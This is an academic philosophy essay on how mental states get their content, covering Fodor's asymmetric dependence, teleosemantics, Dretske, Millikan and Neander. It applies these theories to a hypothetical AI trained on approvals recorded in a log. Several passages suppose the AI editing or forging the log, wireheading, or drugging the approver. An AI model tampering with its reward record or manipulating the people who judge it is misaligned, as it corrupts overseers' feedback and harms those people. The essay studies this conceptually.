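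One difficulty is explaining why the state means "dog" and not "dog in good light at a reasonable distance", since the second phrase also describes what causes it under those conditions. Fodor also asked why the meaning should stay the same when conditions change. If the state means "dog" in daylight, someone could hold that it means "dog or fox" at dusk. Some unwanted causes also operate under normal conditions, as when the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs.

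The proposal also cannot rule out the intermediate causes between the object and the state. In good light, the retinal image still causes the state, as the dog does, and better conditions only make the dog and the image occur together more reliably. In the approval example, normal conditions would presumably include a working key, a careful person and a secure log. These conditions exclude the accidental press and the forged entry, the cases that could have distinguished the judgement from the log.

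Other philosophers kept the idea of normal conditions but took the standard of normality from natural selection, which led to theories of selected function. Fodor rejected the whole strategy. Boghossian quotes him as saying that people think of cows for all sorts of reasons, and that their thoughts are about cows regardless. Fodor called this the robustness of meaning. He concluded that a theory should explain how the many causes a symbol has in ordinary life are related to one another, rather than look for special circumstances in which it has only one kind of cause.

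### Asymmetric dependence

Forged banknotes circulate only because genuine ones do. If people stopped accepting genuine notes, forgeries would be worthless too, but genuine notes would still circulate if every forger retired. Fodor proposed that wrong causes of a mental state depend on the right cause in a similar way. He published a first version of the theory in 1987 and a revised one in 1990. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, a state "X" means "dog" if it meets three conditions:

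1. It is a law that dogs cause "X"s.
2. If anything other than a dog causes "X"s, its doing so depends on the fact that dogs cause them, and the fact that dogs cause them does not depend on it in return.
3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of how one connection grew out of another.

In *Double Disjunctivitis*, Mariano lists a fuller set of conditions, which also requires that dogs have actually caused some of the tokens and that other things have caused others.

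Foxes cause "X"s because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs no longer caused "X"s, foxes would not either. But if people learned to recognise foxes in any light, dogs would go on causing "X"s. Likewise, the law that dogs or foxes cause "X"s holds only because the law that dogs cause them does, so the basic cause is being a dog, not being a dog or a fox.

Fodor included condition 3 because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food made the dogs salivate, and after training a bell did too. The bell had this effect only because food had it first, yet nobody thinks that saliva means food. Fodor also had to allow for unusual ways of learning a concept. Someone might acquire the concept of a dog by looking at foxes, but her thoughts would not therefore be about foxes. He therefore required that breaking the basic law would immediately break the others.

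It is hard to say what breaking a law amounts to. Fodor disliked analyses in terms of possible worlds but sometimes used them for want of anything better. In those terms, "cow" means cow if there is a possible world in which only cows cause "cow" tokens, and that world is closer to ours than any in which other things cause them and cows do not. Boghossian argues that this account also relies on a special situation in which a symbol has a single cause, which Fodor wanted to avoid. Without a world in which cows are the only cause, nothing would make "cow" mean cow rather than a more complicated property such as "cow, together with one of the other causes". Fodor would therefore have to specify the special situation without using the notion of meaning.

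Critics have also asked why the dependence should exist at all. A token of "X" is presumably some pattern of activity in the brain, and many things could produce that pattern. If foxes produce it only because dogs do, the natural explanation is that the pattern means "dog" and foxes look like dogs. But meaning is what the theory is supposed to explain. Electrodes make the problem worse, since a current in the right place could produce the pattern whether or not dogs ever do. Condition 2 would then fail for almost every mental state. An engineer can likewise write values directly into a network's internal state, so every state of such a system has at least one cause that depends on no other.

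Things that nobody can tell apart cause a different difficulty. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which they could not distinguish. If either mineral had stopped prompting the word, the other would have stopped too. Because this dependence is symmetric, the theory implies that the word means neither. Sincere approvals and approvals due to a drug may be related in the same way, if both move the person's finger in the same way and the system receives only the result.

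*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes a more general criticism. The basic law, which is supposed to fix content, works through a mechanism, part of which the other laws usually do not share. If that part is removed, dogs stop causing "X"s but other things still cause them, so the other laws do not depend on the basic one.

### A single log

The approval example has this kind of mechanism. Neither Fodor nor the critics discussed here applied the theory to a machine trained on approvals, so the argument below extends his conditions beyond their work. It assumes that R becomes active whenever the system reads an approval from the log.

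If someone forges an entry and R becomes active, the disjunction problem arises again, because R could mean "approval" or "approval or forgery." Fodor would ask which causal link to R depends on the other, the one from approval or the one from forgery. The table gives the result of breaking one link at a time while leaving the rest of the equipment alone.

| Link broken | Does her approval still cause R? | Does an accidental key press still cause R? | Does a forged entry still cause R? |
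|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement to finger | no | yes | yes |
| Key to log | no | no | yes |
| Log to R | no | no | no |

Cutting the wire between the key and the log stops the person's approval from activating R, but an entry in the log still activates it. If the system instead stops reading the log, her approval has no effect on R. Her effect on R therefore depends on the log's, but not the other way round.

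The log entry therefore meets the conditions, but the person's approval does not. It is a law that entries cause R. The judgement, the finger, the key and the forger all cause R only because entries do, and would stop causing it if entries did. Approval fails condition 2 because forged entries do not depend on it. The fox, unlike the forger, is supposed to lose its effect on people once dogs lose theirs.

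A defender of approval might reply that forged entries work only because real approvals once produced entries worth learning from. This is probably how the system developed, but it is the same relation as the one between the bell and the food, which condition 3 excludes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reaches a similar result for a case in which dogs affect a mental state through only one visual pattern. Changing how dogs look would break the state's connection to dogs but not its connection to the pattern, so the state is about the pattern. The encyclopedia calls the assumption of a single pattern unrealistic for perception, but that assumption accurately describes a system with one approval log.

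Better security would not change the direction of the dependence. If Lund signs each entry with a cryptographic key and the system ignores unsigned entries, entries are harder to forge. But a validly signed entry would still activate R when Lund had not approved, and her approval would not activate R without a signed entry, so R would be about signed entries. Similarly, if the program copies each entry into memory before using it, R depends on the copy as it previously depended on the entry. With a single chain, the theory always implies that R is about the last link that every route to R must pass through.

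All this assumes that the system keeps reading the log. Many language models stop learning from the marks before anyone uses the models, and R then responds to other things, such as thanks in a user's message. Since the theory considers only what R depends on now, it gives no special reason to say that R is about the training log. The conclusion also applies to goals only if goals get their objects from states that register things.

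### Many routes to the same person

Fodor knew that his theory seemed to imply that thoughts are about their proximal causes, such as sensory stimulations. A cow makes people think of cows only by affecting their senses, and the right stimulation would have the same effect without a cow. Fodor replied, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that nobody can say which stimulation that is. A glimpse, a smell or a distant bell may be enough for someone who knows about cows, and almost any stimulation could do the same for someone with suitable beliefs, so thoughts of cows don't depend on any single stimulation. The only candidate left is an endless list of stimulations joined by "or", and Fodor held that a simple concept cannot mean such a list.

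Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge the reasoning behind this reply, and Boghossian accepts its conclusion only for the sake of argument. Whatever its general merits, the reply fails where there is one log, because the list of proximal causes that can carry the person's approval to R then has only one item, and an engineer can name it.

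Suppose the system also sees the person's face, hears her speech and reads her written comments. If someone cuts the log, her approval can still reach R in other ways, so the link between her approval and R no longer depends on the log. But the other links to R don't automatically depend on approval instead. If someone blocked every route from the person, a forged entry or an actor's smile would still activate R. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that with several sensory routes there may be no law on which all the others depend, and then the theory assigns no content.

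Fodor's reply gives "approval" as the answer only if the list of channels is open, as it would be for a system that could learn to recognise approval from kinds of evidence it had never met. A large number of channels is not enough, because a fixed list can itself supply a definite content, as four channels do with "an entry, a smile, spoken praise or a good review". Dretske's 1986 answer to the distality problem also relies on a system with several routes to one distal feature.

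A system of that sort might also stop responding to channels that had gone wrong, such as log entries that no longer matched what the person said and did. Entries would then affect R only as long as they were connected with approval, which is the direction of dependence that Fodor needs. But the system would probably take some time to notice the mismatch, and until it did, forged entries would still affect R. Fodor required the other laws to fail at the same moment as the basic one, so a strict reading of condition 3 would still count against approval.

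What R is about also depends on how engineers combine the channels. Suppose a reward model turns the log, the face, the speech and the comments into one score, and only the score affects R. The person can still affect R in many ways, but only by changing the score. On Fodor's conditions, R is then about the score, because someone can activate R without her by setting the score directly, but she can't activate R if the system stops reading the score.

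## Content from selected function, 1984–1996

Fodor's conditions concern only what R depends on now, but R also has a history. A training process built it and kept it because of something it did. According to a family of theories called teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on this kind of history, specifically on the job for which selection favoured the state or the mechanisms that make or use it. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces the approach to work that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published in the mid-1980s.

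### Proper functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function and the noise is not, although doctors find the noise useful. Teleosemantic theories usually explain the difference by history: there are hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped. Karen Neander turned this idea into a definition in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A proper function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever meets both of these conditions:

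1. Earlier items of X's type did it, and so contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including those they shared with relatives).
2. This effect caused natural selection to favour the genotype that gives rise to X.

Because the definition refers to what earlier items did, an item can have a function that it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A definition based on present abilities would imply only that the damaged gland has different abilities from a healthy one. Calling the gland defective in this sense describes it and does not imply that anyone ought to repair it.

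Proper functions let a theory of content allow for error. If a state's function is to occur when a dog is present, a fox that triggers it causes a failure and does not become part of what the state is about. History also offers a reply to Fodor's objection that a fox would have triggered the pupil's state during training if one had walked past. A fox that never walked past did nothing to preserve the mechanism, so it has no bearing on the mechanism's function. Similarly, forgeries that never happened during training did nothing to preserve R, but genuine log entries did happen during training and accompanied every approval.

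An AI has no genotype, so this argument needs a broader notion of selection than Neander's. Papineau and Dretske both allowed learning to create functions, and Justin Garson later argued that selection can happen without reproduction, when some things are kept and others are lost. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this to artificial networks. Training preserves combinations of weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) that have the right effects and changes those that do not. If training stabilises a feature because of an effect it has, the feature then has the function of producing that effect.

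However, something does not have a function just because its effects make it persist. Butlin cites the example of a hose leaking gas that poisons everyone who comes to mend it, so the leak lasts, even though leaking is not what the hose is for. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who argues that natural selection and learning from feedback both create functions, because both build complex systems that achieve results reliably. Shea does not look for one general definition of function. Biologists and philosophers also dispute the historical approach itself. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) criticises the selected-effects account, which it describes as the most widely accepted historical account of function in biology.

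Functions can also change. The forelimbs of a penguin's distant ancestors were for flying, but its flippers are not. Some philosophers therefore assign functions based only on recent selection. On their view, if developers train a network to predict text and then train it on approvals, the second stage can give an old component a new function.

### Producers and consumers

Teleosemantic theories disagree about whether an internal state's content is fixed by the mechanism that produces it or by the mechanisms that use it.

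Dretske and Neander explain a state's content mainly by how the state is produced. By the late 1980s Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that learning can supply this function. Butlin illustrates the account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When such pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. If the bird pecks and the pellets taste good, learning connects that state to pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. The state now represents red pellets, and it causes the pecking because of what it represents.

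Neander's later theory is causal. A sensory system has the function of responding to red if selection favoured it because red things caused it to enter a certain state, and that state then represents red. But selection for responding to red things also favours responding to the light they reflect, so she needed a further condition to exclude the light. Dretske had met the same difficulty with bacteria that steer by magnetic north.

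Millikan bases a signal's content on how the signal is used. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The beaver that slaps is the signal's producer, and those that dive are its consumers. Mann and Pain (2021) explain in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that the consumers' function determines which condition the signal has to match, and that the signal is supposed to match it because producer and consumers evolved to work together. Diving helps a beaver only when there is danger, so the slap means that there is danger at that time and place.

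To find the condition, Millikan looks for what she calls a Normal explanation. We take the past occasions when consumers did whatever caused their kind to survive, and ask what had to be true of the world for them to succeed in that way. Those occasions can be rare. Even if beavers usually splash at harmless noises, a splash still means danger if the few real dangers account for the survival of diving. A signal therefore does not need Dretske's probability of one, and Millikan's theory can accommodate an approval log with one forgery in a thousand entries, or far more.

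Signals also belong to systems. In a honeybee's waggle dance, the length and direction of the run correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. Millikan calls this correspondence a mapping rule, and it gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

Papineau also explains content by how beliefs are used, but begins with desires. He roughly equates a belief's truth condition with the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If I want food and go to the fridge because of a belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because food being there would make the trip succeed. Actions usually depend on many beliefs, so Papineau compares different sets of beliefs that have one member in common. Even then, true beliefs do not guarantee success, which also depends on things like gravity and oxygen that the person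 may have no beliefs about.

### The frog that snaps at black dots

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its usual habitat many of these are flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. Whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake depends on what the frog's visual state represents, and teleosemantic theories disagree about that.

| Philosopher | What the state represents | Is a moving pellet a mistake? |
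|---|---|---|
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no |
| Millikan | frog food | yes |
| Nicholas Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | yes |
| Manolo Martínez | something like a fly | yes |

Fodor used the frog to argue that selection cannot determine what the frog's state represents. Suppose that all the flies in the habitat, and nothing else there, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would then have brought the same benefits as snapping at small, dark, moving things. If we may describe the function either way, it does not give the state a single content.

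Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" seems to help. He described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers of holes, and only the smallest, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, since they are the ones that reach the bottom, but the selection is for smallness, since only size affects whether a ball gets through. Selection can therefore favour things for only one of two properties even when the two always occur together.

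Artiga notes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that philosophers have often tried to solve the problem with this distinction, and that it does not work. In the frog's case, unlike the toy's, both properties made a difference. Small, dark, moving things affected the frog's eye, and their nutrients kept the frog alive. Neander described a similar case in antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them live on higher ground, where better pasture improved their health and chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Sober's distinction can exclude a property that merely accompanied the causes, but it does not single out one of the causes.

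Neander and Millikan each add a principle for choosing between the candidate contents. Neander points out that the frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. Her theory leaves less room for error than Millikan's, but it does leave some. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

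Millikan argues that the state represents food because food is what the tongue and stomach need. Critics reply that these organs also need the food to be uninfected and no crow to be nearby, and that the content becomes absurdly specific if it includes those conditions. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if information about those conditions reached the eye, and none does.

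Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives these colour-blind animals a pleasant internal state whenever they see red. Each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents a place without snorf, and the kimu do not represent red. Pietroski finds this incredible, since kimu would happily walk up to a red flag among a group of snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But Pietroski's description is better for predicting where the kimu will go next. A trained AI raises the same issue if what it responds to differs from what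 its developers valued in its behaviour.

Artiga's more recent answer separates two sources of indeterminacy. The candidates may be different links in a causal chain, such as a mosquito and the light it reflects into a dragonfly's eye, or different properties of one thing, such as being a mosquito and being nutritious. He thinks Millikan's theory already deals with the first kind. Dragonflies catch their prey in about 95 per cent of cases, guided by neurons that respond to small moving targets. The presence of a mosquito, rather than the light on the retina, explains how the motor system gets food once these neurons have fired.

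To determine which property a state represents, Artiga first lists the properties that a minimal Normal explanation of past success must mention, leaving out constant background conditions such as gravity. The state represents the property on the list that best explains why the others tend to occur together. He illustrates this with cystic fibrosis, which explains why some patients have both inflamed lungs and reduced fertility, while neither symptom explains the disease. Similarly, being a mosquito explains why a thing is both small and nutritious. The proposal requires objective facts about which explanation is best, and Artiga accepts that how to rank explanations remains unsettled. He offers his conditions as sufficient for some representations and says they may need amending for beliefs and desires.

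### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact replica of him. This replica, Swampman, talks and jokes as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But selection played no part in making Swampman, so if functions come from selection, his eyes have no function, and on most teleosemantic theories his thoughts have no content. Many people find this hard to believe, especially if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content.

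One reply is to define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions as soon as he exists. But this theory has met heavy criticism.

Millikan and Neander keep the historical requirement and reject the intuition. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, although no such thing is possible if water is H₂O. Content may also have a nature that we cannot discover by imagining cases. That nature would depend on history, as being someone's offspring does. An exact replica of a woman's son would not be her son. Papineau replies more modestly that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so it does not matter whether a merely possible creature would have thoughts. Peter Schulte objects that if teleosemantics claims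 to say what content consists in, it cannot also allow content without selection.

The objection also applies to machines. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a system that developers trained on Lund's approvals. The accidental system would produce the same outputs as the trained one, and if the trained one would edit the log when it could, so would the accidental one. Yet a historical theory implies that only the trained system has a goal. The theory can also attribute a goal to an ordinary copy of the trained system, because someone made the copy from the original and did so because the original worked.

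Butlin accepts that an accidental replica would not be an agent at first. He takes the same view of a more realistic system, which learns by imitating the recorded choices of another system that had learned from reward. The imitator behaves like the original, but its own training did not respond to the effects of its outputs, so on his account it has no goals. It is therefore risky to infer that a system is harmless because it has no goals in his sense.

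### What a desire is for

The approval that would satisfy R has not happened yet, which is a difficulty for a causal theory of goals. Theories based on selected effects avoid this difficulty because they use the effects that R, or states like it, had in the past. Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. Some past process favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, because it had that effect. The process may be natural selection or individual learning, where the effect was a reward.

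Critics have given examples of desires that do not fit Papineau's theory. Someone can want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which nobody has wanted before. People want sunny weather, though wanting it does nothing to bring it about, and some people want to die. Papineau could answer that simple desires and beliefs give concepts their content, and that people then combine those concepts into new desires. Nobody has yet worked out this reply in detail.

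Papineau's account also has a version of the frog problem. A desire for food causes bodily movements, then eating, then the absorption of nutrients, and finally greater fitness. Selection favoured the desire because of all these effects. In 1998 Papineau proposed that a desire is for its most immediate effect, at the level of analysis where the desire appears as a single component. This excludes absorbing nutrients and greater fitness, but it is controversial whether it leaves exactly one candidate.

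Millikan gives a similar account of what she calls imperative representations. A descriptive signal has to match the world for its consumer to succeed, while the consumer of an imperative signal has the function of changing the world until it matches the signal. The same kind of mapping rule determines what counts as a match. A bee dance is both descriptive and imperative because it corresponds to where the nectar is and to where the other bees are to fly.

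Dretske's 1988 book connects desire with learning. A rat repeats whatever brought it food when it is hungry, but not when it is full. For Dretske, hunger is a desire for food because it is the state in which food reinforces behaviour. Timothy Schroeder developed a related theory in 2004, and later defended it with Nomy Arpaly. On their view, wanting something is treating it as a reward, meaning that representing it as the case contributes to a signal that drives learning. This definition does not mention action, so someone can want sunny weather. It also implies that Warren Quinn's imaginary man, who turns on every radio he sees but gets nothing out of it, has no desire to turn them on. However, the theory explains what a desire is for by the content of another representation, so it needs a separate theory of that content.

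Reward theories of desire don't settle whether the reward is, for example, food or the signal that food causes in the brain. Butlin raises this question in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), which asks whether AI systems should aim at what human reward functions favour. He understands a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable when learning what to value. What this function favours might be a good target, since food and some kinds of social contact are rewarding, and a life full of them could include real friendships. But standard reinforcement learning treats reward as an input to the agent, while animals must generate their own reward signals from what they perceive. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concluded that the agent in the theory corresponds to something inside the animal's mind. If so, a life of electrical stimulation to the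 brain could be highly rewarding. Butlin adds that people may have several reward functions, or none.

Engineers call it wireheading when a system produces its own reward signal without the events that the signal normally records. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, uses it to argue that wanting is not for the signal. If it were, the best life would consist in pressing a button that maximised the signal, and love and science would only be ways of obtaining more of it. People regard such behaviour as a disorder and can resist it on reflection. De Font-Reaulx explains this by separating two jobs that standard theory gives to reward. In a common learning rule, a system updates its estimate V of the value of a situation s by the error

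δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, and expected nothing, then r = 1, V(s) = V(s′) = 0 and δ = 1. The sound gains value. In this rule r teaches the system, but it does not follow that r is what the system is trying to get. If r is only evidence of value, a signal from a button is misleading evidence, and an agent that knows where it came from can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion.

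A forum post, *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, makes the same proposal in its title. One discussion of the post considers a sadist who enjoys hurting people but does not want to do it. This difference between his enjoyment and his values is difficult to explain if reward constitutes what he values. Another post, *Two notions of a goal*, distinguishes the states an agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, from the measure by which it represents a state as valuable. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that neither the expected value of actions nor the intrinsic reward of outcomes fully explains where an agent's values are.

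The evidential view is more persuasive when it rules out an object of wanting than when it identifies one. De Font-Reaulx defines the hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, by its role in motivation. He says a man could organise his life around holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. So even if R treats log entries as evidence, they need not be evidence of Lund's approval. In the learning result, the estimates approach the hidden quantity if the signal is right on average, but not if it misleads systematically, for example by responding to sugar when healthy eating is what matters. Entries that an AI could forge at will would mislead it in this way unless it discounted its own forgeries, and it would need some other evidence of approval to see a reason to do so.

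### What training selected

In the simplest version of the approval example, each training update depends on L. Training reinforces the computations that produced a piece of work if Lund presses the key by accident, but not if she approves of the work and the key fails. Her approval affects training only by causing an entry, which suggests that R has the function of obtaining entries. Butlin's account of goals gives the same result for the system as a whole. He holds that reinforcement learning creates goals because it promotes one kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction, and here that feedback is the entry.

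The comparison with Sober's balls is imperfect, although his distinction seems to support this conclusion. The balls' green colour did not help them through the holes, whereas Lund's approval did cause the entries. Her judgement, her key press and the entry are more like the successive benefits of the antelopes' haemoglobin, and selection favoured R for producing the whole series. To single out the entry, we would have to add that a goal is about the last effect before selection acts. That rule would imply that an animal's desire for food is a desire for offspring.

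Papineau's rule favours immediate effects. When R registers approval, the log is closer to it in the causal chain than Lund is. When R is a goal and steers behaviour, Lund is closer. The system produces some work, Lund judges it and presses the key, and then the log changes. The rule therefore favours her judgement over the log entry. But the work is a more immediate effect than either, so R might be a goal of writing clear explanations, in which case it is about neither Lund nor the log.

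Artiga's rule could also favour Lund's judgement. The judgement explains why the movement, the key closure and the entry occurred together, and none of them explains the judgement. However, the rule applies only to conditions that the explanation of past success has to mention. If the entry is enough to explain why training kept R, the judgement is not a candidate. Artiga also designed this step for several properties of one thing, such as a mosquito, so extending it to the links of a chain would need a separate defence.

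The training history therefore suggests that the AI's goal is about the log, if a goal is about whatever selection responds to directly. The theories of desire give some reason to doubt that premise, because few people think a wish for food is really a wish for whatever natural selection responds to.

### What the designers selected

Developers also choose among trained systems, and they may base their choices on something other than the log. Suppose they train two systems, and one of them learns to edit the log. It receives at least as much reward as the other, but the developers discard it when they find out. They keep the other because people actually approve of its work. At this stage, log entries count against a system if nobody approved of the work, while approval can count in its favour even if it was never logged. If the developers' choices give R its function, that function is to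 obtain approval.

One way to understand this is to treat the developers as a process that keeps some systems and discards others, and to ignore what they think. Functions from design would then be naturalistic in the same way as functions from training. But developers learn about approval through surveys, complaints and sales figures, and a system that corrupted all of these would survive. This is the problem of the log again, with more records. Developers can keep adding records, for example by visiting Lund and asking her. Their choices may therefore follow her approval more closely than any single log does, but they still cannot select against a failure they never detect.

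Alternatively, the function could come from what the developers intend. A device could then have a function before anyone has tested it. Mann and Pain describe car headlights that come on when a sensor detects that the light has dropped. If mud covers the sensor at noon and the headlights come on, the sensor's signal is wrong, because the engineers designed it to correspond to the light around the car. But the signal's content then comes from the engineers' thoughts, which would make the account circular as a theory of where content first comes from.

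Shea nevertheless allows functions from design alongside functions from selection and learning. A defender can avoid the circle by saying that natural selection and learning give content to human intentions, which then give functions to machines. Every step is natural, so the account can be naturalistic. But R's content is then derived from the developers, and the account explains it only if a theory of human content succeeds first.

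The two histories can also combine in the training process itself. Millikan proposed that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, and Butlin notes that methods of learning have functions of their own, which come from evolution or design. If developers built the training process to produce systems that serve people, R may inherit that function even though each update responded to the log. A similar conflict occurs when a rat learns to press a lever for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value. The sweetness reinforced the pressing, but evolution presumably favoured learning from sweet tastes because they usually came with food. The pressing achieves the result that reinforced it, but not the one for which the ability to learn from sweetness evolved.

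The two histories also differ in which events count as errors. The table is based on the assumption that the function from training concerns log entries and the function from design concerns Lund's approval. R may register approval, seek it, or do both.

| Event | If training fixes the function | If design fixes the function |
|---|---|---|
| A forged entry makes R register approval | R is correct | R is mistaken |
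| Lund approves, the key fails, and R registers no approval | R is correct | R is mistaken |
| R leads the system to edit the log | R achieves its goal by an unusual route | R has not achieved its goal, and the system is defective |
| R leads to good work and Lund approves, but the key fails | R has not achieved its goal | R achieves its goal |

A system can fail without being defective. A healthy frog gets no food when it snaps at a pellet, and a working system gets no entry when someone else breaks the key. Editing the log is harder to classify. During training, entries came from approvals, so an edited entry does not arise in what Millikan would call the Normal way, even if R has the function of obtaining entries. She could therefore call the edit abnormal without conceding that R is about Lund. But if R is a goal of obtaining entries, even an abnormal edit satisfies it.

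In the drug case, whether drugging Lund into approving counts as success depends on why the developers kept the system. It counts if they kept the system because people approved of its work. If they kept it because it served people, the drugged approval does not count, and R was never just about her approval. The developers may have had both reasons, and unless they once had to choose between a system that people liked and one that did them good, their past choices do not show which reason gave R its function.

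## How far along the chain content reaches, 1986–2022

Training selected R for responding to log entries, and through them to approvals. A theory based on selection therefore needs a further rule to determine which link of the chain R is about. Dretske described this difficulty in "Misrepresentation" (1986), and philosophers have since proposed several rules. Nearly all of them concern perception, so R in this section is a state that registers approval. If a goal gets its object from such a state, the rules apply to goals too.

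### The bacterium's magnet

Some ocean bacteria need surroundings with very little oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads them down into oxygen-poor sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they follow it upwards and die. This looks like a mistake, even though nobody assigned the magnetosomes a meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Dretske thought the case was less clear than it looks. If the magnetosome's function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, the bar magnet has caused an error. But if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnetosome has worked correctly in an unlucky place. Selection does not decide between these descriptions, because the bacteria's ancestors reached the oxygen-free sediment by following the field, so selection favoured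 indicating both.

A system with a single approval log is in the same position as the bacterium, with a forged entry in place of the bar magnet. R's function might be to indicate approval or to indicate an entry, and on Dretske's account the training history does not settle which. In a passage that Justin Garson quotes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Dretske says that such a simple detector has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". There is therefore no answer to whether R was wrong about the forged entry. Asymmetric dependence at least gave a definite answer, that R is about the log.

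### Several routes to a snake

Dretske next considered an animal that can either see or hear a snake, where either is enough to produce the same internal state. The state indicates neither the retinal image nor the sound, since it can occur with only one of them. The snake is present in both cases, so the state seems to be about the snake.

However, "a snake-like image or a snake-like sound" also fits both cases. If the bacterium had light sensors as well as magnets, its state could indicate "magnetic north or reduced light". A third sense would only add a third alternative.

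Dretske answered that some animals can keep adding to the list of stimuli. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn to recognise them by a new smell. At any moment only a limited number of stimuli can trigger the rat's snake state, but the list changes as the rat learns. The state therefore indicates snakes throughout the rat's life, but not any fixed list of stimuli.

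Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning and unchanging meaning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. Garson defends the proposal but corrects one detail. Dretske spoke as if the state had a changing content (the current list) and an unchanging one (the snake), and only the unchanging one mattered. Garson replies that the current list was never the content, because the species' mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the animal's learning recruits, not to that particular list.

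This correction suggests another proximal candidate, because "a stimulus that learning has recruited" also stays the same while the list changes. The best reply on Garson's behalf is probably that snakes explain why the rat recruits some stimuli and not others. Whether a similar reply works for an AI depends on how the AI recruits stimuli. Suppose a system begins with one log and learns to treat Lund's tone of voice as a sign of approval because her tone predicts log entries. Entries then explain why her tone is on the list, and R could be about entries and whatever predicts them. A system that could stop relying on a log that had gone wrong would be different, because no single channel would determine which others were added, and "approval" would much better describe what the channels have in common.

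### The toad's worm detector

Dretske's answer relies on learning, so it does not cover perceptual systems an animal has from birth. Neander developed a rule that covers these too, with the toad as her main example. T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain become active when a worm moves past, and the toad then usually tries to catch it. A strip of cardboard moving lengthwise also activates the cells, but food of the wrong shape does not. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, uses these two facts to explain why Neander thinks the cells represent something small and elongated that moves parallel to its long axis, and not food.

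That settles which property of the worm the cells represent. To exclude the light and the retinal image, Neander added the condition that the content is what the system responds to as an end, not as a means. The visual system responds to retinal images as a means of responding to worm-like objects, and not the reverse, so the cells represent the object. Garson describes the same asymmetry by saying that the retinal image carries information about the worm, but not vice versa.

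These two descriptions can give different results for the approval example. In the causal sense that Neander uses, a log entry carries information about the judgement that caused it, but the judgement carries none about the entry. On that description, R is about the judgement, even with a single log, and a forged entry makes R mistaken. On the description in terms of means and ends, the result depends on where R gets its function. If R gets it from the developers, who installed the log to record approvals, then entries are the means and approval is the end. Training by itself doesn't order them this way, because each update depends only on the entry.

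The toad and the AI benefit from different points in the causal chain. Worms feed toads and light does not, so responding to light is only a means of getting food. Millikan's theory can use the same fact. In the simplest version of the approval example, the log entry is both the signal that the system reads and the reward that strengthens it. The entry therefore plays the role of food, but it is at the near end of the chain. The argument that the toad's state represents the worm rather than the light then gives no reason to think that the AI's state represents anything beyond the log.

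### Behind the judgement

If content always belongs to the end and never the means, it may reach past the person to something further along the chain. Peter Schulte argued in *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) that Neander's rule has a problem of this kind. In his thought experiment, as Garson describes it, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to snap only at red insects. The toads respond to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's rule their visual state represents potassium. But Neander held that perceptual states represent surface features, not hidden ones.

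Lund's judgement also has causes, such as the quality of the work, her employer's instructions, and her mood. If approval is a reliable sign of good work, R might register approval only as a means of registering good work, and Lund would have the same role as the toad's retina. Some developers would be pleased, because they wanted good work and used her approval to measure it. In Yudkowsky's example, too, the intended object was the strawberry, not anyone's opinion of it. But the rule can just as easily give R a content nobody intended. R might be about her employer's policy if Lund approved only of work that agreed with it, or about a drug if she approved only on days when someone had drugged her.

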